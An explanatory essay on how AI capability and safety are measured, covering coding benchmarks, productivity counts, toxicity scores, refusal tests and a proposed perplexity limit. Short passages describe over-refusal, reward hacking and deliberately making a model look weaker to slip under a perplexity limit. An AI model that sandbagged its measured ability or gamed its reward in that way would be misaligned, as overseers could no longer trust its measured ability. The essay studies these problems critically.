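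METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure to get an adjusted score, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

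After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap in scores was 35 points.

The maintainers rejected patches mainly for poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the reported problem. The third reason is the most serious for the benchmark, because the tests were supposed to show that the problem was fixed. The reasons varied from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

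The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the problems and doesn't present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Maintainers' decisions are also an imperfect measure, since they rejected a third of the human patches. The gap was 18 points for the scikit-learn project and 43 for pytest. One maintainer did all the pytest reviews, so that person's strictness may explain part of the difference.

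Tests can check some of what maintainers want. *SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) built 303 repair tasks around requirements from real review comments, with separate tests for the fault and for the reviewers' requirements. Of 644 AI repairs that fixed the fault, 221 (about a third) failed the tests for the reviewers' requirements, even though those requirements were part of the task.

### Why OpenAI stopped using the benchmark

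OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because its tests rejected good patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

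In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require a detail that a correct solution doesn't need. One issue is a request for a diagram tool to show the types of a program's variables. The tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a model that solves the problem but calls its function something else fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the task description left out.

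OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions during training. All three models it tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected pattern for the Django username task when given only the task's number. Contamination makes the flawed tests more misleading, because a model that has memorised the original fix can supply names that the issue doesn't give. It can also raise a score without anyone intending it to, so it isn't in itself evidence of optimisation.

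The best model in 2023 solved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench tasks, and by early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Epoch AI once estimated that only 5% to 10% of the Verified tasks were faulty, but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July. By then, scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. These faults could raise scores as well as lower them. Human reviewers judged that in 9.4% of the tasks, the tests checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass.

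Faulty tests can still put models in the right order. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) audited another benchmark, SWE-Milestone, and found that 25 of its 98 graded tasks had a test that depended on a name or file location the model couldn't have worked out. Removing those tests changed some scores, but the models' ranking held up.

Newer benchmarks also try to include more of a software developer's job. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports on SWE-CoWork, a November study that placed models in a simulated company where 26 colleagues held scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but fully completed fewer than 8% of their 101 assignments. Some of that difference could arise because a model must pass every test to complete an assignment.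 If an assignment had six independent tests and a model had a 63% chance of passing each, it would pass all six about 6% of the time.

OpenAI dropped two benchmarks while scores on them were still rising, which is good evidence that it hadn't come to equate software skill with those scores. But the scores had practical consequences. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly to help decide whether a model had reached a given level of risk, and Ganhotra (2026) observes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that companies use coding scores to choose which tools to buy.

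### A company that ordered twice the output

Employers also need to measure software work, but they can't give their staff hidden tests. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

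The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI wrote about 90% of all pull requests. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 46% to developers' use of AI, though they are more confident that AI use increased the number than they are about the size of the increase.

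Developers do not seem to have gamed this target by splitting one change into several, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 and very small ones became less common. Output also hardly changed when the order was announced. It rose when each developer began using AI and kept rising over the following months. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change didn't rise either. That makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but the code could still be slowly becoming harder to maintain without more reversals. Pull requests that fixed bugs rose even faster than pull requests in general, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code. Under the company's measure, a developer who introduces a bug and then fixes it has produced two pull requests instead of one.

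As the volume of pull requests grew, the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. A pull request merged in 2026 had therefore often received less human scrutiny than one merged in 2024, although the company counted them the same way. Using AI to reach the target also changed what the target measured, which is a kind of construct drift.

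The study shows AI doing a large share of the real work at a commercial software company. The company clearly optimised for merged pull requests, and its order defined productivity by them, but the study doesn't show whether its engineers came to think of productivity that way.

### From code written to software used

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at several stages for more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone. A commit is a recorded change to the code, and a release is a packaged version for people to use.

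| What is counted | Output compared with no AI tools | What "productive" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | Writing more |
| Commits | 2.8 times | Making more changes |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | Proposing more changes for review |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | Contributing to more projects |
| Releases | 1.3 times | Publishing more versions |

A manager who counts commits would report a gain of 180%, while one who counts releases would report 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to replace the other. If both had equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), the formula would be

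output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If human effort stays at 1 and code doubles from 1 to 2, output rises by only 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by just 26%, because output would still depend on human effort.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps increased moderately overall, but their total use in the first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four. The data can't show whether the new apps are worse or people need more time to find them.

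Counts of releases or downloads are incomplete too, because one release may contain a single correction and another a year's work. The marketplaces also exclude most software sold to businesses and programs that companies write for their own staff. A hospital that builds a better rota system for its nurses may save them hours every week without adding to the download count.

### Tasks that a program can check

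*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and its performance on open-ended ones. One reason to expect such a gap is that developers have to fall back on rubrics when training models on tasks that have no test.

There is good evidence for the gap. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers by leading AI agents. UK AISI, a government institute, finds expert-level performance in some verifiable domains but lists hard-to-verify tasks among AI's remaining limitations. METR's maintainers found a gap even in small software repairs.

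The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker, because showing growth requires judging successive models in both ways. METR did this with its five models. Their scores with maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their test scores, but the difference was only marginally significant. It shrank to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error, when METR included only models that had led the field at their release. For scikit-learn, the gap narrowed. The rejected research papers come from a first round of evaluations, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat with newer models. An accept-or-reject verdict could also hide progress, because a hopeless paper and a nearly acceptable one both count as failures.

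METR also estimated the length of repair, in human working time, that a model could complete half the time. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, this rose from 4 minutes to 50 when success meant passing the tests, and from 2 minutes to 8 when maintainers judged the repairs. These estimates are rough, and GPT-5 reached only 2 minutes with the maintainers. The tests greatly overstated what the models could do, but the maintainers also saw improvement between the two Claude models.

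## Safety judged by toxicity scores and refusals

Developers also have to decide whether a model is safe to release, but no program can check safety the way it can check a software repair. Two especially common substitutes have been a toxicity score for the text a model writes and a count of how often it refuses harmful requests.

### A score built for comment sections

Perspective API is a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Publishers such as the *New York Times* used it to moderate comments, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave the discussion, a definition that suits comment moderation.

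To train the system, Jigsaw had three to ten crowdworkers judge each comment. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains that if six out of ten called a comment toxic, its label was 0.6. The model then learned to predict these labels. For a later version, described in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) trained a model first on web pages and about 4.6 billion messages and comments, then on 38 million records that people had labelled.

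Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions let crowdworkers call it toxic for either reason. It is also doubtful that rude comments drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds led them to spend less time there.

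In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used Perspective's toxicity score to test language models. They needed an automatic measure because they had far more text than people could read. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half to use the first half as a prompt. The model continues each prompt 25 times, writing a dozen or so words each time, and Perspective scores every continuation. One of the two main results is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. For OpenAI's GPT-2, that share was 48% among prompts that weren't toxic themselves.

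That figure is high partly because 25 attempts magnify a small rate. If each continuation has the same independent probability *p* of reaching 0.5, then

probability of at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵

RealToxicityPrompts measures how often Perspective flags at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt as toxic. If each continuation independently has only a 2.6% chance of being flagged, the result is 48%. Counting this way also magnifies the scorer's mistakes. If Perspective wrongly flagged 1% of continuations, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still get 22%.

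Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's verdicts with their own and found that the two matched on 88% of a sample of web documents but only 80% of a sample of GPT-2's writing. They also warned that the tool was biased against minorities. Other researchers adopted the test anyway. Google used it on a large model in *GLaM* (2021), and Stanford included it in HELM, a collection of tests for comparing language models. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. In 61 of them it helped to evaluate language models, and in 29 it filtered their training data.

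### What the score gets wrong

Perspective scores a short text without its context. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, give the example of a researcher who says they launched some experiments with a bug in them, then adds that the experiments should all be killed. Without the mention of experiments, the call to kill them all sounds like a threat.

Perspective's errors affect some groups more than others. Jigsaw reported early on that the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later studies found that Perspective too readily flags African-American English and slurs that a group has reclaimed. It gave an abusive word a toxicity score of 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi. Outsiders can measure these differences but can't explain them, because Jigsaw hasn't documented who the raters were.

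It is also easy to misread the score. Gehman and colleagues treated it as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated it. But Jigsaw calibrated it on a set of texts that was half toxic, as Hartmann and colleagues note. Suppose that only 5% of what a model writes is toxic and that its texts otherwise resemble Jigsaw's. The chance that a text scoring 0.7 really is toxic is then

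(0.05 × 0.7) ÷ (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 11%

Participants in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found more toxic comments at higher toxicity scores, but they did not find more toxic comments than harmless ones in any score band.

### Working to lower the score

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind tested what happens when developers try to lower toxicity scores. They used three methods on a small model: removing high-scoring pages from its training data, steering it away from toxic text as it wrote, and rejecting toxic drafts. They filtered the training data with Perspective because it most closely matched the test.

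With all three methods, the share of non-toxic prompts that led to a high-scoring continuation fell from 44% to 1%. Human raters also found the text less toxic, so much of the improvement was real. But after the strongest treatments, most of the texts that still scored above 0.75 were false alarms. For one heavily filtered model, 30% of the texts scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose 100 texts get high toxicity scores, of which 80 are toxic and 20 are false alarms. If training removes 78 of the toxic texts and none of the false alarms, 20 of the remaining 22 are false alarms. Lowering the score further would mostly remove harmless text.

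The filtering also made the model worse at predicting text in general, and most of all at predicting text about marginalised groups and tweets in African-American English. Perspective scores could not reveal this decline. If Perspective wrongly flags a dialect as toxic, filtering removes the dialect from the training data, and the model then scores better on the test because it does not write in that dialect.

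Hartmann and colleagues conclude that researchers' working definition of toxicity was reduced to one system's threshold. This describes many researchers' practice more accurately than their beliefs. Welbl and colleagues adopted Perspective's definition partly because it made their results comparable with earlier ones, so the need for comparison helped determine what "toxicity" meant. But they also wrote that the benefits of reducing toxicity "must ultimately be defined by human judgement", and they paid for human ratings as a check.

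### New versions and a closing date

Jigsaw sometimes retrained Perspective, which was sensible because slurs and coded insults change, but it didn't number the versions or announce every update. When Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same RealToxicityPrompts sentences in February 2023, the number of prompts rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023).

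They also rescored the texts that 37 models had written for HELM. The share of text scored as toxic changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in the ranking. The least toxic models hardly moved, but one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Models in that part of the ranking had very similar scores, so a small change could move them many places.

Perspective will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and offers users no direct help in moving to another. Pozzobon and colleagues had advised researchers to rescore old texts whenever they compare a new model with earlier ones. From January 2027, nobody will be able to do that or check a published score. Comparisons between models scored at the same time will still be meaningful, but researchers won't be able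 to add new models to them.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to study the tool's errors and to compare a replacement with it, but not to score a new model's output. The most widely used open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it keeps much of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

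### Counting refusals

A politely worded recipe for a poison would get a low toxicity score, so developers also send models harmful requests and count how many the models refuse.

This example uses four invented models, 100 harmful requests and 100 innocent ones. Some of the innocent requests sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds or shoot a portrait at night.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Innocent requests answered | Average |
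|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Moderate | 90 | 95 | 92.5 |
| Strict | 98 | 85 | 91.5 |

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful requests. Over-refusal tests such as XSTest and OR-Bench also include harmless requests, so they require a model to tell the two kinds apart. By that standard, a model that refuses everything is no better than one that refuses nothing.

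The average in the last column still gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight, as if they were equally common and equally bad. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones and 99,900 innocent ones. The strict model would answer 2 of the harmful requests and refuse 14,985 of the innocent ones, while the moderate model would answer 10 and refuse 4,995. Stopping eight more harmful answers may well justify 9,990 extra refusals if those answers are instructions for a weapon, but probably not if they are insults.

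Testing a model on a list of harmful requests and a list of harmless ones still misses some safety failures. If a parent asks how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous because a toddler has swallowed some, refusing to answer is unsafe, but an over-refusal test would count it the same as refusing to help someone kill weeds. The tests can also miss the effect of repeated attempts. If a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer.

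Developers publish their safety results in the system cards that accompany new models. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and found no broad safety test that developers apply consistently across the leading models. Companies differ in the requests they use, the number of attempts they allow and the judge that marks the answers. Ulurmak and Kurban treat a system card as good evidence of what a developer tested, but not as independent evidence that its model is safer than another. Even if two companies report refusals and over-refusals, an over-refusal rate of 2% at one may not be better than 5% at the other, because the first company's innocent requests may have been easier.

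### Comparing 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing rank models alike. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which concern safety. They read what each benchmark's makers claimed to measure and put similar claims under one label, such as refusal, bias or privacy. Then they ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings within each label. They left out eight benchmarks whose rankings were unreliable.

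Their measure of agreement was the rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, and *n* is the number of models, then without ties

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of all *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose one test ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks the same models 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four models' positions differ by one place between the two rankings, so the rank correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0.

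Benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning and knowledge mostly agreed with one another, but safety benchmarks often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks with the same label had correlations near or below zero. A buyer who wanted the model with the best refusal score could therefore choose a quite different model depending on which refusal test they used.

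Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more innocent ones. This suggests that the models differed more in caution than in their ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. If so, a developer could raise a model's refusal ranking just by making it more cautious.

#### The effect of the format

Desai and colleagues also tested whether benchmarks agree because they share a format, such as multiple-choice questions or free answers marked by an LLM judge. They used the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal because each group has more than one format. When they distinguished three formats, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they only separated benchmarks marked by an LLM judge from all the others, the coefficient for a shared format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no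 longer predicted greater agreement.

The second result is less clear than it looks, because free-answer refusal tests often use LLM judges, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a test's format from that of the concept it measures. In one case where the two can be separated, a multiple-choice refusal test ranked the models more like other multiple-choice tests than like LLM-judged refusal tests. Choosing the safe option from a list may be a different skill from declining to write something.

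Some safety tests may measure ability rather than safety. BBQ, a test of social bias, might describe Maria and John going to the gym together and then ask who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reads carelessly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ agreed more with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests. Even so, according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models. A company could improve that result by building a model that reasons better but is no less biased.

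#### Several things called safety

Weak agreement doesn't prove the tests are bad. Doctors assess a newborn with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone. Desai and colleagues point out that the signs in such a score need not correlate. A baby can have a strong pulse and limp muscles, and the doctor needs to know both.

Safety may involve several separate behaviors. A model can refuse to help make a poison but still flatter its users, or guard private data but produce stereotypes. Even "refusal" covers different decisions, since a company could reasonably block weapon designs and allow crude jokes. Two refusal tests that use different requests could therefore both be right and still rank the same models differently.

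When two safety tests disagree, splitting each into random halves could help show whether the tests are unreliable or their makers had different goals. If the halves of each test agree, each test is probably measuring something stable, and the makers have chosen different things to measure. If even the halves disagree, the scores are mostly noise. In either case, a single number for "safety" would hide the disagreement.

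### Who decides what "safe" means

When tests disagree, people who can make one of them the standard gain some power over what "safe" means. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that this power now lies mainly with well-funded institutions. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that ordinary, well-meant practices can systematically harm some groups. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

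1. Benchmark makers turn disputed concepts into scores, often without a clear definition or evidence that the score fits.
2. A few of these benchmarks become standards that researchers, buyers, journalists and regulators rely on.
3. High scores bring prestige, citations and trust, so researchers work to raise them.
4. Elite universities and rich companies create the most influential benchmarks, and everyone else has to compete on their terms.
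5. People come to see the benchmark's definition as neutral, and work that doesn't raise a recognised score no longer looks like progress.

Branford and Kraft call the result an avoidable injustice. Nobody designed it to do harm, but the most powerful companies could change it and haven't.

There is good evidence that benchmark makers score disputed concepts, since about half of the 445 benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues did so. The history of Perspective also shows a score becoming a standard and developers working to improve that score. Branford and Kraft use this example and cite Hartmann and colleagues, but Kraft is an author of both papers, so they aren't independent. The rescoring by Pozzobon and colleagues is independent of both. It also gives the clearest sign of power over a concept, because it shows that Jigsaw nearly halved the number of prompts scored as toxic in a standard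 test by updating its software, and most users had no way of knowing.

Jigsaw doesn't seem to have sought that power. Academic researchers chose its tool to test language models because it was available and could handle the volume, and Jigsaw is now giving it up. This fits Branford and Kraft's claim that such power can arise without anyone intending it.

The claim that others must compete on terms they didn't set is harder to assess. Branford and Kraft cite earlier work by Kraft and others showing that mostly Western, elite institutions created popular question-answering benchmarks. That shows who makes the tests, but not that outsiders can't change them. Anyone may publish a benchmark, but Branford and Kraft answer that few become standards. Over-refusal tests are a partial counterexample, because their makers changed what counted as a good result by showing what refusal tests had missed.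 Branford and Kraft could reply that these critics had to build another benchmark to be heard. But the argument becomes difficult to test if successful and unsuccessful challenges both count as evidence for it.

The evidence is weakest for the last step, the redefinition itself. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and that neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI, which built it, disclosed this until OpenAI announced its o3 model. They also quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said the benchmark results for the company's Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit". These cases show companies influencing or gaming tests, but they don't show that people changed their idea of mathematics or intelligence. Branford and Kraft also cite the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems. A benchmark's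 definition would become part of those rules only if regulators accepted that benchmark as proof of meeting them.

Safety benchmarks also disagree more than would be expected if one group had fixed the meaning of "safety", which counts against the strongest version of the argument. The frequent use of BBQ suggests that companies that choose which results to publish may have more influence than the people who write the tests.

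The argument would be weakened further if developers regularly dropped popular benchmarks once critics exposed their flaws, as OpenAI did with two coding benchmarks, or if small research groups' tests became standards as often as equally good ones from large companies. Perspective's closure will also test the argument, because researchers who study toxicity will have to choose a new tool. If they go back to asking what harm they want to measure, and for whom, Jigsaw's definition was mostly a convenience. If they choose whichever tool best reproduces Perspective's old scores, Branford and Kraft will have a much better case.

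## Perplexity as a proposed limit on AI capability

Perspective's toxicity score became a standard for language models without anyone planning it. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed writing a different score, perplexity, into a rule from the start. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and they suggest perplexity as the measure. No such limit exists yet, so critics can examine the score before anyone's plans depend on it.

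### Calculating perplexity

A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. It gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If these are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *pₙ*, then

perplexity = e^(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*) ÷ *n*)

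Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 0.693 and 1.386, which average 1.04, so the perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.83. The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every token a probability of 1 would score 1.

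OpenAI reports the figure before the last step (1.04 in this example), which researchers call log-perplexity or pretraining loss. It tests its models on internal code excluded from their training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A recent model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76.

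### Why OpenAI wants a limit based on it

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman set out on November 30 the principles that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that a company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before it passes each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

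OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that AI developers use many techniques, but mostly to harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to compress a very large body of text. Compression and prediction are equivalent here because a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. If surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, perplexity tracks general ability even when nobody has thought to test for a particular skill. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be.

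Perplexity also has an advantage over training compute as a quantity to limit. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, and a METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks such gains account for much of the recent acceleration in AI research. A limit on perplexity would capture these gains because they lower a model's perplexity, even when the computing power used in training stays the same.

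In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, which leaves little time to work out how to monitor the resulting models.

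The sevenfold figure comes from only 13 models and one company's code, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, partly because newer models train more heavily on code. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't mean that models are gaining abilities seven times as fast, because nobody has a reliable way to convert a fall in loss into a gain in ability.

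### What happens after pretraining

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied on December 4 and published the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

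Pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, along with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
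| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that stopped companies from going below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, and Pachocki acknowledges that this kind of reasoning doesn't lower perplexity. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

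For years, perplexity alone would have shown very little of the progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

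Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress a limit would leave untouched. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models whose weights are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted

capability = *a* + *b* × log-perplexity + *c* × release date

*c*, the yearly gain among models with the same perplexity, was 6.9 points on Epoch AI's index, while the best open models overall gained 13.3 points a year. The ratio is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), so if the result also held for the leading companies, freezing perplexity would slow progress by about half. The estimate was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code or on web pages, which partly answers Ord's worry about code.

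Ivanov is unsure whether it would hold under a limit. Companies would probably work harder on whatever the limit didn't cover, which would make *c* larger. But reinforcement learning might yield less and less without better pretrained models to start from, which would make *c* smaller. Nobody has data from a period when such a limit applied.

One safeguard is to measure the finished model as well. Kaplan proposes combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had already written about limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two disagree less than their published exchange might suggest. If companies could average the measures, a good result on one might offset a worrying result on another. Giving each measure its own limit would prevent that.

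OpenAI wants to limit AI's ability relative to people, but a log-perplexity of 0.70 doesn't show how far ahead of a person a model is, or at which tasks. Extra measures of capability would help with this too.

### Making a model look worse

Kaplan objects that companies could game the measure by optimising for it, as law schools did with their ranking. The law schools wanted to look better, whereas a company approaching a perplexity limit would want its model to look worse.

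This would be easy to do crudely. If the company trained the model in the four-token example to give the last token a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.25, perplexity would rise from 2.83 to about 11.2, although the model would predict the other three tokens as well as before. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it would give some real words a probability of zero.

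An inspector would notice a missing letter, but other changes are harder to judge. A company might switch to predicting several tokens at once, or train on data that makes the score worse in a way that is hard to undo. It might have good technical reasons for either, so inspectors could disagree about whether it had cheated. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think inspectors would need to read the training methods and data. Inspectors might also train the model further to see whether it quickly recovers an ability the company had hidden.

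Scores can also differ without any cheating, because companies split text into tokens differently. The probabilities in the four-token example multiply to 1/64. If another company's model gave the same text the same total probability but split it into six tokens, the perplexity would be 2 instead of 2.83, because the calculation averages over more tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic much closer to any fixed limit.

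Measuring per character instead of per token would remove most of that problem, and Ivanov made a similar correction. Each company also tests on its own code, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared test set. Leaks would matter less than they did with SWE-bench Verified, because a model that had memorised the test would have a lower perplexity, which would bring its developer closer to the limit.

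### Moving the work elsewhere

A company could also report its perplexity honestly, stay within the limit, and put its computers and researchers into reinforcement learning instead. This displacement of effort needs a different safeguard than gaming does, because an auditor who checked the score would find nothing wrong.

Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Reinforcement learning makes a model better at whatever earns the reward, which may not be what its developers wanted. The small medical model that learned to pile up checklist items is a mild example. Kaplan's warning is still a forecast. Progress during the years when OpenAI's loss stayed flat shows that companies can improve models greatly through later training, but no limit was in place then, so it doesn't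 show how much further a limit would push them.

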